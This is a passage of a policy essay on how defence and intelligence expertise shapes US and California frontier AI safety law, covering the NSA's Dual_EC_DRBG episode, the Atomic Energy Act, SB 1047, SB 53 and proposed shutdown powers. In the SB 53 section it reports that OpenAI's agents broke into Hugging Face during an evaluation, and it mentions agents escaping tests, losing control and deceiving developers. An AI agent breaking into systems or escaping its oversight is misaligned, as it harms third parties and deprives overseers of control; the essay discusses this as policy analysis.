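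NIST made a mistake whether or not the algorithm had a back door. Its staff admitted that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was one, when they should have asked whether to include "an algorithm in our standards that could have a trapdoor". The first question required them to judge the NSA's honesty, but they could have answered the second using only mathematics that was already public.

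NIST's staff were also poorly placed to challenge the NSA. According to Felten, none of them was then an expert in elliptic curves, the branch of mathematics behind the generator. They were short of time, so they concentrated on the generators they understood and left this one to the NSA. The law allowed NIST to reject the NSA's advice, but NIST did not have the staff to evaluate it. CAISI is short of staff too, and could end up in the same position if it had to assess the NSA's findings on a frontier model.

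### What the outside reviewers recommended in 2014

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology said that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted", and that this required more technical staff and more help from academics and other outsiders. The committee did not tell NIST to stop consulting the NSA, but it asked NIST's leaders to review the legal requirement to work with the agency and to seek changes wherever that requirement got in the way of writing the best standards.

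The individual reviewers were more specific. Preneel wanted a public record of every comment the NSA made on a draft, and ideally an end to NIST's duty to coordinate with the agency. Felten wanted NIST to design standards so that nobody could hide a back door in them. For example, it could have chosen P and Q at random in a public ceremony. Lipner wanted NIST to publish an unclassified evaluation of every new standard, with results that matched those of any classified evaluation by the NSA.

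Lipner and Ellen Richey, who ran risk management at Visa, disagreed about what should happen when the two agencies clash. Lipner wanted NIST to take such disputes to the White House, where officials could weigh security against trade and the country's reputation. Richey advised against appeals to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's commitment to technical merit. Her caution seems right for questions such as whether a random number generator is secure, which politicians can't settle. Lipner's approach fits better when the dispute is about how much risk the country should accept.

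The committee also favoured open competitions. NIST chose DES's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, in a contest that attracted cryptographers from around the world. Preneel notes that the standard now protects classified data as well. An open process can evidently produce a standard good enough for government secrets.

By contrast, unexplained choices can remain suspect even when they were probably made honestly. The NSA also generated 15 elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. Researchers have since found that the curves are sometimes vulnerable to a side-channel attack, which uses information that a device leaks while it computes. This weakness was not planted, and Preneel says most experts believe the curves have no back door. Felten still wanted NIST to generate new curves in public, because NIST could not say how many the NSA had tried before it picked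 these.

NIST told the reviewers that it would now name the NSA in any standard the NSA contributed to. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes after the review. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (Regenscheid, 2016) sets out the final version.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress had been more careful about a military adviser's rights when it decided who should control atomic energy. The Army, which had run the wartime project to build the bomb, helped draft the May-Johnson bill of 1945, according to the online history *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. President Truman called for its quick passage that October. General Leslie Groves, who had led the project, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the House that the proposed commission needed sweeping powers to prevent misuse. *The Manhattan Project* records that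 some leading physicists, including Enrico Fermi, found the bill acceptable, but many scientists in the project's laboratories did not.

The objectors campaigned against the bill's provisions for military oversight, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes, and Congress and eventually Truman turned against the bill. Yet it too provided for civilian control, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. As with the AI bills, the dispute was partly about how much influence the armed forces would have inside a nominally civilian body.

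Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill at first gave the military no part in running the commission. Groves then persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board, according to the Nuclear Museum. Both houses passed the amended bill, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave decisions about atomic energy to five full-time commissioners, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That gave them more independence than the FRONTIER Act would give its under secretary, who would answer to the Commerce Secretary.

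The commission had two advisory committees. The General Advisory Committee had nine civilian members, dealt with science and technology, and met at least four times a year. The Military Liaison Committee represented the War and Navy Departments. The commission had to consult it on every matter the committee considered relevant to military uses, so the commissioners could not bypass it by calling a subject civilian. A serving or retired officer also had to run the commission's division for military applications.

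The commission had to keep the liaison committee fully informed about military matters, and the committee had to keep the commission fully informed about the two departments' atomic work. An AI law could copy this exchange by requiring the NSA to report what it learned about dangerous models to the civilian regulator, and giving the NSA the right to see the regulator's own results.

If the liaison committee thought the commission was harming the armed forces' ability to do their job, it could complain to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. If either agreed, he could take the matter to the President, who had the final say. The Act did not freeze the commission's work in the meantime, whereas the later NIST memorandum did freeze NIST's work during a dispute. Both the Secretary and the President could be held responsible for the result.

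Civilian control did not make atomic policy public. One of the Act's purposes was to control scientific and technical information, and the commission made the material for atomic bombs. The law determined who made decisions and who could challenge them, but outsiders still could not check most of the advice.

### Publishing a cipher and publishing an AI test

A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret. NIST can therefore publish the whole design and invite anyone to try to break it. But publishing a test of an AI model's hacking skill can reveal a working attack, so outsiders often cannot check such tests for flaws the way cryptographers checked Dual_EC_DRBG.

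DES is the better comparison, since publishing the reasons for its tables would also have revealed a method of attack. That secret lost its value once outside researchers had found the method. Some secrets in AI tests will lose their value too. Once the owners of a power grid have repaired the flaw behind a test, officials can usually publish the test and let others judge its quality. A law could require officials to consider publication at fixed intervals.

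For tests that must stay secret, Lipner's paired evaluation is probably the best substitute. A civilian office would test the same models on unclassified tasks and publish the results. If the NSA called a model dangerous and the civilian office found it harmless, the NSA might still be right, because its tests may be harder. But the NSA would have to explain the difference to someone with a security clearance.

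Time is a bigger obstacle. DES lasted for more than 25 years, long enough for outsiders to discover why its tables were good. AI models change so quickly that a benchmark could be obsolete before anyone outside the government could examine it, so reviewers would have to see it before it came into use.

Independent experts are harder to find in AI than in encryption. Academics with no commercial stake could study Dual_EC_DRBG from its published description. Checking a test of a frontier model requires access to the model and a lot of computing power, and many of the people who have both work for the developers.

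The NSA's motives are also less clear in AI. A secretly weak cipher clearly helps an agency that reads messages. A badly set AI threshold could help it in either direction, since a low one would bring it more models to examine and a high one would spare the companies it depends on. NIST could have chosen P and Q at random, but an AI threshold cannot be set that way because someone has to judge how much danger is too much. Legislators can still ask NIST's better question, which is whether a safety law should depend on a secret pass mark that the NSA could move. They do not have to decide whether the NSA would move it for its own reasons.

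The atomic precedent is limited in a different way, because the Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's fissionable material and the Act required it to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards. AI companies own their models, so a civilian regulator would need legal powers over private property that the commission seldom had to use. Companies would challenge those powers in court, and the regulator could not defend them by citing secret advice.

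## How defence expertise has reached state AI bills

People with defence experience have mostly advised state legislators on AI bills as private citizens, after leaving the government. The legislators have no equivalent of the military committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. California has the longest record of this informal advice. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a frontier AI bill there in February 2024, and most of the public evidence about defence advice to the states concerns that bill.

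### The weapons and cyberattack clauses of SB 1047

Wiener's bill, SB 1047, dealt mainly with dangers that defence agencies study. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, gives the bill's definition of a "critical harm". The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. Other grave harms to public safety and security counted if they were as severe.

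The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol that specified tests for it and make sure the model could be shut down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate from an outside auditor.

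The June draft would have had a new state Frontier Model Division judge the quality of those tests. The division would have been under a five-member board, with one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and two chosen by legislative leaders. The version that reached Governor Gavin Newsom expanded the board to nine, with one seat for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and another for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Either a retired Pentagon scientist or a university biologist could have filled the weapons seat.

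The June draft also gave a small role to the national laboratories, which include Lawrence Livermore in California, one of the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Laboratory representatives would have joined the consultants planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The consultants' first task was to study how to deploy large AI models safely.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The committee's opening summary mentions other advocacy groups in favour and trade associations against, but no defence agency on either side. This is weak evidence that the agencies stayed out, because a legislative summary would not record a private conversation with Wiener's staff. The bill relied on NIST, the civilian standards agency, for federal technical knowledge, and developers were to take its published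 standards into account.

### Two retired officials

*Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office dated 21 August 2024, names two former defence officials who endorsed the bill. John (Jack) Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of the office that now promotes the use of AI across the armed forces. Andrew Weber had been Assistant Secretary of Defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Shanahan called SB 1047 a "balanced legislative proposal" that picked up where President Biden's AI order left off.

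Weber had worked for years on the weapons covered by the bill's first definition, so his opinion on whether they belong in an AI law deserves considerable weight. Shanahan knew how a huge organisation adopts AI, though he retired in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared.

It is much less clear that either man changed the text. In a letter ten days earlier, Wiener said he had worked with startups, large companies, investors, academics, "national security experts" and others. He credited the open-source community with several substantial amendments, but did not name the security experts or point to a clause they had improved. The weapons and cybersecurity seats on the final board might reflect their advice, but a legislator could have thought of those seats without it.

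The two former officials spoke for themselves. The press release cites no statement by the Pentagon, which may have agreed, disagreed or had no view, though readers could mistake the officials' old titles for its approval. Retired officials are largely free of the legal limits on lobbying that serving officials face, and they are no longer in a chain of command headed by the man who negotiates AI contracts. But some go on to advise contractors or investors, so a sponsor who quotes them in support of a bill should find out whom they work for now.

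### Lofgren's letter and Newsom's veto

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote to Wiener in the summer of 2024 to oppose Senate Bill 1047. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) quotes her complaint that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and the displacement of workers.

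Wiener replied that the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on power grids and banks, and that these worries were widespread among national security experts. He quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, who had told the New York Times that technology companies should not decide "the fate of our national security" without constraint. Rice was speaking about AI in general, so her remark supports the worry but has little bearing on the bill's details. On biology, he cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon.

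On the neglected harms, Wiener explained that California usually takes up one subject per bill. The session had started with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still under consideration, including bills on deepfakes and automated discrimination. This is a reasonable answer to Lofgren. It also partly answers the worry that security specialists will crowd out privacy and civil rights, because legislators can pass other bills alongside those the specialists shape.

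Lofgren's stronger objection was that the standards the bill referred to did "not yet exist". Wiener pointed to a detailed draft from NIST and to promises AI companies made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, but a draft of good practice does not establish how much risk is acceptable.

Eight California members of Congress then took the unusual step of writing to Newsom about a state bill, and they too called its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it in late September. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, his main complaint was that the bill covered every large model regardless of risk and left out smaller models that might be dangerous. That complaint is about where to set the threshold, and a career in weapons defence gives little special authority on that question.

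### The 2025 expert report and SB 53

Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of AI researchers for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they published in June, drew on empirical research, history and simulations. According to Jackson, it found that evidence of AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had grown in the three months since the first draft. The evidence included developers' reports of "capability jumps" in their own models. Because the companies had made the danger public, the researchers could learn about it without classified information. But they had to trust the companies' reports, which is one reason they recommended third-party testing.

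Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law later in 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise that replaced regulatory control with transparency. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's requirements for outside audits and a shutdown capability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection again lists three advocacy groups as sponsors, two of which also sponsored the earlier bill, and describes SB 53's supporters as a broad coalition of technology advocacy groups.

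Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, a civilian office that also handles earthquakes and wildfires. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the office must also let members of the public report incidents. According to the law's findings, in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), timely reports let the government monitor emerging dangers and respond to them. The law exempts developers' reports from the state's public records act, so the public will see little of them, as might also have happened if the Pentagon had been in charge.

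After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of that office's homeland security division, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 covers a narrow set of incidents and, according to Mission Local, only those outside an evaluation, but the break-in began during one. The federal AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The table compares what developers must do under each version.

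| | SB 1047 (June 2024 draft) | SB 53 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for a report | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| What counts when an AI acts without permission | Conduct that demonstrably raises the risk of a critical harm | Conduct that causes serious harm, or deception of the developer outside a test | Any loss of control, even without injuries |

Wiener is probably right that the 2024 definition would have given officials a better case for demanding a report. But OpenAI could still have argued that breaking into a platform for sharing models did not "demonstrably" raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

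### How federal knowledge gets to Sacramento

The emergency office has begun to add its own technical staff. In June 2026 the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) placed one AI adviser, Michael Chen, in the office and another in the state's Department of Technology. Chen came from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do. There he helped review a developer's report on the risk of sabotage by its agents. He had also dealt with CAISI on frontier AI evaluation, according to CCST (2026). His brief includes cyber defence and the dangers of AI systems that developers use internally. The state has therefore gained some federal experience through a civilian evaluator, without approaching the Pentagon.

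The office also runs the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose duties under state law include sharing information with federal agencies. If the NSA or CISA wanted to warn the state that attackers were using a particular model, it could already send the warning to the centre. But the centre's job is to protect networks, and the warning may come with conditions that prevent the centre from sharing it with the people drafting a bill.

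SB 53 itself contains a more surprising route for defence expertise. California's emergency office may accept a federal reporting rule or guidance document in place of the state's if it is roughly as strict or stricter. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is designing a federal system for AI companies to report breaches and jailbreaks. If California accepted it, a developer could meet its state duty by reporting to the federal government under Michael's definitions, without the state ever having to ask him for advice. California should read those definitions closely before agreeing.

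*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report by outside experts led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, also examines how to put SB 53 into practice, including how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Chen co-wrote the report, and its advisory group included Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Philip Zelikow of Stanford, who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission. Zelikow has long experience in national security but, again, took part as a private citizen.

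Civilian experts have conflicts of interest too, so a legislature that avoided the Pentagon because it buys AI could still end up with advisers who later join companies that sell it. Two people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined companies that SB 53 regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic and Dean Ball went to OpenAI.

### New York and Illinois

Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Alex Bores, the assemblyman behind New York's RAISE Act, once worked for Palantir, the company that built the Pentagon's Maven system. He also draws on defence reasoning, telling Mission Local that in national security "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do". His background may have influenced how he thought about the bill, but it is not evidence that any agency advised him. The act gives oversight of developers to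 a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which otherwise deals with banks and insurers.

Illinois' SB 315 went further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly independent audit. Coverage of California's bills mentions the New York and Illinois laws only briefly and does not include whom their drafters consulted, so it does not show whether defence specialists were involved. Better sources would be the committee hearings in Springfield and New York's bill jacket, the file of letters the governor receives about a bill before signing it.

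### California's recommendations of November 2026

After the summer's break-ins, Newsom revived several ideas from the bill he had vetoed. On 18 September he signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consult the emergency office and "national experts", but the order names no federal agency for it to consult.

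Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the results on 18 November and listed four outside advisers:

- Jason Goldman led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years, and later became the White House's first Chief Digital Officer. He sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity.
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, studies AI alignment and the design of legal and technical systems for AI. She is also on the faculty of the Vector Institute.
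- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
- Rob Reich, a professor at Stanford, studies the governance of new technology. He was a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

Three of the four have worked for the federal government, but their official biographies mention no post in a defence or intelligence agency. The announcement does not explain the choice. It mostly presents the federal government as failing and in need of correction, and it quotes Newsom as saying that Trump was "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Politics may have made both sides reluctant to work together, particularly since Newsom is a likely candidate for president in 2028.

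The central recommendation is that the state should set minimum safety and security standards, which each company now sets for itself. Licensed auditors would turn the standards into tests, apply them throughout a model's training and use, and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state might assign auditors to companies so that they would not have to please the companies that hired them. A METR employee had told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

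The standards would refer to national and international ones, so defence expertise could enter the new rules without California officials consulting the Pentagon. The October 2026 practices on runaway agents, which the NSA helped to write, are an obvious candidate for such a reference.

Another recommendation would let the state shut down a model in an emergency. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift it once the danger had passed. The emergency office would then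 investigate what happened.

California's ability to use its shutdown power would depend heavily on what the state knows and when. If an agent escaped from a company's test, the company's logs would hold most of the evidence, and auditors could pass it to the state. If foreign hackers had found a way to use a model against water systems, the NSA might be the only body that knew, and it could warn the company or the White House without telling California. Even if it told a state official with a security clearance, the state might be unable to show a judge the evidence. California could probably use its shutdown power well against accidents but much less well against foreign attacks, unless a federal agency agreed to help and to declassify some of the evidence.

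The state would also gain power to limit recursive self-improvement. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. He warns that drafters must define "AI research" so that a company can't avoid the rules by relabelling the work. People who have trained frontier models can help with that definition, and the Pentagon's experience as a buyer doesn't make it a better source.

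All of this still needs legislation. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly. Wiblin notes that when Becerra welcomed the plan, he mentioned standards, verification, incident reports and shutdown power, but not the cap on self-improvement. A law that passed in 2027 in the ordinary way would take effect in January 2028. The state could act sooner with a two-thirds vote in both houses or a special session, but would then have less time to hire specialists. The plan covers only catastrophic risk, so it does not directly address discrimination or the safety of children.

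### Does national security belong to Washington?

OpenAI raised national security when it opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, and argued that Congress should deal with the matter. Wiener's reply summarises OpenAI's letter without giving the reasoning behind it, but the argument is familiar and has some force. The federal government conducts foreign policy, runs the armed forces and holds the intelligence about hostile states. A state regulator might slow down an American developer without knowing how close a foreign rival was, or demand information about a weakness that the NSA wanted to keep secret.

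States do lack this secret knowledge, including the NSA's threshold. How much that matters depends on what officials have to decide under a given law. Under SB 53 they receive documents and incident reports, which they can read without knowing what Chinese hackers are doing. Under the proposed shutdown power they would have to judge whether a threat is imminent, and without secret intelligence they could make serious mistakes. The national security argument is therefore a better reason for caution about the 2026 plan than for leaving transparency laws to Congress.

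Some defence veterans support state rules on AI safety. Shanahan praised SB 1047 for dealing "at the state level" with risks to national security, and Weber also supported the bill. They are only two people, and their former department might have disagreed, but their support weakens the argument that anyone with security experience would want states to leave AI safety to the federal government.

The other common objection is that fifty states could split the market with conflicting rules. The 2025 California report treats this as a serious concern and favours aligning the state's standards with those of other jurisdictions. So far the split has been modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and foreign proposals repeatedly include the same four measures for developers, and that the state bills that passed were those closest to what companies already did. Stronger rules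 could change this. Developers generally sell the same model everywhere, so if California halted a model or capped research on its successor, people in Texas would be affected without having had a vote.

Supporters of state action reply that protecting residents from dangerous products is a normal part of a state's job. The 2025 report called keeping citizens safe a "fundamental obligation" of states. Wiener added that Congress had passed almost no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks", and that Californians would have no data protection if the state had waited. Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local in 2026 that they did not regret signing the letter to Newsom. Khanna still prefers federal regulation and wants a national AI safety institute to oversee reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the Hugging Face attack. But two years after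 the veto, Congress had still not passed a general frontier AI law, which makes the advice to wait for one harder to accept. OpenAI's leaders now want California to strengthen SB 53.

National security concerns have helped to defeat some state laws, though they do not automatically override them. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe in the Holocaust era. The president had negotiated a voluntary process with foreign governments for settling those claims, and five of the nine justices thought California's mandate undercut him. The case is a weaker precedent against SB 53 than it looks, although a developer could point out that Trump has also chosen a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The insurance case depended on agreements with other countries and on contracts signed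 abroad decades earlier. SB 53 deals with companies that do business in California now, and Trump's order is an instruction to his own officials.

Wiblin, who supports the California plan, also expects companies to argue that the rules restrict free speech, that they reach beyond the state's borders, or that a sudden shutdown denies a company due process. Objections about the state's reach would be strongest if an order interfered with a model that the armed forces were using. This may be a smaller problem than it seems, because Anthropic, at least, cannot control Claude once it is on the Pentagon's systems, so an order to the company would leave those copies running. An order to stop training could still delay the next version. A drafter could exempt copies on federal networks and require the emergency office to notify a named federal contact before halting anything else, or immediately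 afterwards if there was no time. The Pentagon could then explain what the order would disrupt, but the state would still decide.

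## What stands in the way of consultation

Suppose an aide to a state senator is drafting a bill that would cover any AI model capable of a serious cyberattack. She wants to know which test to name in the bill and what score should bring a model under the law, so she emails a program manager at DARPA. No general federal rule forbids him from answering a technical question from a state legislature. But he needs the Pentagon's permission and works for an administration that opposes state AI laws, so he may well decide it is safer not to reply.

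### The anti-lobbying statute

A cautious federal employee might first worry about Section 1913 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It bars using money appropriated by Congress, including for salaries, to influence officials on legislation or policy. Congress passed it in 1919 and extended it in 2002 to cover attempts to influence "an official of any government", which includes a state senator.

The ban applies only to communications meant to make an official favour, adopt or oppose something. An explanation of how to measure a model's hacking skill is not covered unless it also urges the senator to vote for the bill. The statute also has an exception for federal employees who communicate with an official "at his request", but it is clumsily worded, and a strict reader could limit it to an agency's own requests for new laws. The aide can reduce the risk by having the senator sign the letter and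 by asking for facts rather than an endorsement.

The Department of Justice's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 1913 to “Grass Roots” Lobbying* (2005) distinguishes direct contact with legislators from campaigns in which officials urge the public to pressure legislators, and the statute is aimed mainly at these campaigns. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *A Pocket Guide for Scientists* (2020) likewise warns federal scientists not to use official letters or emails to urge people to contact the government about a bill.

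The department's reasons for allowing direct contact apply more strongly to Congress than to a state legislature. One reason it reads the statute narrowly is that a broad reading could interfere with the president's constitutional role in federal lawmaking. The president has no such role in state lawmaking, so a Pentagon official who called state senators uninvited to oppose an AI bill would have a weaker defence than one who called members of Congress. This difference matters less for an official who is only answering a question.

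The risk of punishment under the statute is small. The Department of Justice (1989) noted that prosecutors had brought no cases under it in 70 years. In 2002 Congress replaced its criminal penalties, which had included up to a year in prison, with the civil fines of another lobbying law. The statute probably discourages consultation mainly by making employees nervous.

### White House clearance

Federal agencies must usually get clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, before giving Congress their views on a bill. Under OMB's Circular A-19 (1979), the agency submits its draft letter or testimony, and OMB consults other interested agencies and advises whether the draft fits the president's programme. Agencies should normally allow at least five working days, but a complicated bill can take months.

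OMB director Vought (2025) reminded agencies in *Legislative Coordination and Clearance* that these clearance requirements still apply. He wrote that one aim is for the administration to speak "with one voice" on legislation. He listed informal talking points and written answers to post-hearing questions among the communications that need clearance.

The circular defines a pending bill as one introduced in Congress, so it does not apply to the state aide's bill. But if she asked DARPA to compare her text with the federal FRONTIER Act, and DARPA published the comparison in a special report, the agency would be commenting on a federal bill and would need clearance. She can avoid this by asking only about the state text.

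### The Pentagon's own approval rule

The Pentagon restricts its staff's contact with state elected officials as well as with Congress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, issued the rule in a memorandum on 15 October 2025 (Department of War, 2025). Staff acting in an official capacity must get approval from the department's legislative affairs office before any contact with Congress or "state elected officials". They must also send informal views, drafting help and technical help through that office.

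Before then, agencies and military branches had managed their own communications with Congress, according to Newsday. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, called the change a "pragmatic step" that would make its answers to Congress more accurate and responsive.

The memorandum requires agency directors to handle requests through the senior official who oversees them, and then through legislative affairs. For DARPA, that official is Emil Michael, who negotiates with AI companies and thinks existing law is more than enough for them. He could therefore stop DARPA's answer before it reached the state.

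Few defence employees would risk their careers by talking freely to a senator's aide or a technical adviser in a state emergency office, even though neither is an elected official and a literal reading of the memorandum might allow it. The risk is greater because the memorandum also covers "other legislative correspondence".

Even an answer that nobody objects to may be slow to arrive. A former senior Pentagon official told CNN, in a report carried by KRDO, that the department has thousands of contacts a month with Congress and state officials, and that approving each one in advance would be hard. A question about AI benchmarks from a state senator, who has no say over the defence budget, is unlikely to get priority.

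The rule does not cover what employees do as private citizens. The Justice Department noted in its 2005 opinion that Section 1913 does not affect what private persons say on their own time. A DARPA scientist could testify at a state hearing on his day off if he made clear that he was not speaking for the department and used no confidential information. His superiors might still resent it. The memorandum preserves whistleblowers' legal rights, but these might not protect someone who had only helped draft a bill.

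### The office that already talks to the states

The Pentagon's Defense-State Liaison Office asks state legislatures for laws that help military families, such as laws that make it easier for a soldier's spouse to use a professional licence in a new state. Kentucky's commission on military affairs (KCMA) records a meeting on 4 September 2025 with Sarah Stein, the office's new legislative director, about the department's priorities for the states. The department evidently doesn't think the anti-lobbying statute rules out such work.

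These contacts continued after Hegseth's memorandum. Four weeks later, the Kentucky Legislature's *Meeting 6 Agenda* (2025) listed the Army commander of the Fort Knox garrison and the head of the Kentucky National Guard as speakers at a committee meeting. K105's *Heavrin discusses topics, reviews bills related to families & children, health services* reported that legislators discussed updates from the Guard and the garrisons. The agenda also included a proposal to let personnel from military bases sit on local planning and zoning commissions, which would bring defence advice into civilian bodies.

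The state aide could ask the liaison office to pass on her question. Its staff are unlikely to know much about hacking tests, but they know how to get approval for contact with a state. The department could also add frontier AI to the office's subjects without a new law. But it would first have to want states to legislate on the subject, and the administration has been trying to stop them.

### The Justice Department's task forces

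On 9 January 2026 Pam Bondi, then the Attorney General, announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered inconsistent with its policy of "global AI dominance". The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force absorbed it later that year, according to the law firm Bracewell. The new task force took over its predecessor's work and reporting duties, and also deals with fraud and foreign misuse.

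The task force has no evident power to stop a DARPA scientist from talking to a state, but it gives his department a reason to stop him. Suppose he writes to the aide that her threshold is technically sound. If the state passes the bill and the Justice Department sues to block it, the state's lawyers could show the judge his letter, and the federal government would be attacking a law its own expert had supported. A legislative affairs official could easily foresee this and withhold approval.

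The department might also approve letters that criticise a state bill and hold back those that support it. Each letter could be honest, but the aide would get a slanted impression of what the department's experts thought. The anti-lobbying statute could make this worse. It exempts communications if the Attorney General thinks that banning them might interfere with national security activities. The Attorney General is also responsible for the lawsuits against state AI laws, so the exemption is likely to help officials who oppose a state law more than those who support it.

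It is hard to know how often any of this happens, because an employee who decides not to reply leaves no public record. To get a less slanted picture, the aide could send several agencies the same written questions and publish their refusals along with their answers.

She might also get more help by asking how to make her bill consistent with a federal document, such as the October 2026 practices on runaway AI agents that the NSA helped to write. A state law that uses federal definitions is less likely to conflict with federal policy, so an official could help without seeming to oppose the administration. But any gaps in those definitions would carry over into her bill.

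### Security clearances for state officials

The aide can't simply ask the NSA for the secret pass mark in its benchmark. But the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) created a federal programme for sharing secrets with states. A federal agency must sponsor each applicant, and the Department of Homeland Security can process the application. Access is normally limited to Secret, the middle of the three main levels of classification. For anything higher, the sponsor must decide that the applicant has a "demonstrated and foreseeable need".

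The order's definition of state personnel includes elected and appointed officials, police, firefighters, public health staff and emergency managers. A state senator can therefore be considered for a clearance, but it is less clear whether the senator's aide can, because the order doesn't name legislative staff. Neither is entitled to one. Governors can get access without a background investigation after signing a non-disclosure agreement, but they cannot pass that access on to anyone else.

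A state can keep documents classified up to the Secret level in approved facilities, but Homeland Security or another federal agency must run any site that holds more sensitive ones. The information remains under federal control and is exempt from state disclosure laws, so a journalist could not get it through a state records request.

An official with a clearance could learn the NSA's threshold but could not put it in a bill, because bills are public. Even telling an aide drafting the bill that her proposed score was too high would reveal something about the NSA's number. If the NSA agreed to share the threshold with a governor, he could use it to decide whether to sign the bill, but he could not fully explain his decision to voters. The aide would do better to ask the NSA for an unclassified summary of the types of attack that matter most.

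The programme is more useful for urgent warnings. The order preserves an agency head's power to disclose secrets to people without clearances when there is an imminent threat to life. If the NSA learned that attackers were about to use a model against California's water systems, it could tell uncleared state emergency officials.

### Few specialists and no duty to help

Even if an agency had permission to help, it might have nobody to spare. Horizon describes an "urgent shortage" of government staff who understand AI security. Horizon has an interest in saying this because it runs fellowships that place such people, but the staff losses at CISA and the small budget at CAISI also suggest a shortage.

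NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, gave the NSA's AI centre more work, such as helping companies vet their staff and protect their technology from theft. The centre is also contributing to a study of how to put commercial models on the most highly classified systems. The specialists who do this work are probably the ones who could answer the state aide's question, so a state request could delay their other work.

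NSPM-11 also directs the federal personnel office to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts for the government. If the office let states borrow its members, an aide could get advice from someone with a security background without taking a serving specialist away from the NSA. Congress could require this and pay for it. In the meantime, states can hire their own specialists, as California has begun to do.

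DARPA has little reason to help write civilian AI safety rules, because it funds research and does not regulate. In *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, Austin Carson, founder of the non-profit SeedAI, describes trying for about three years to get Congress to order a study of the risks when several language models interact in military decision systems. He and his allies first wanted the annual defence bill to assign the study to DARPA. Representative Ro Khanna took up the proposal and it nearly passed, but DARPA objected. Carson concluded that the agency avoids problems that others have already worked on and dislikes being told what to do.

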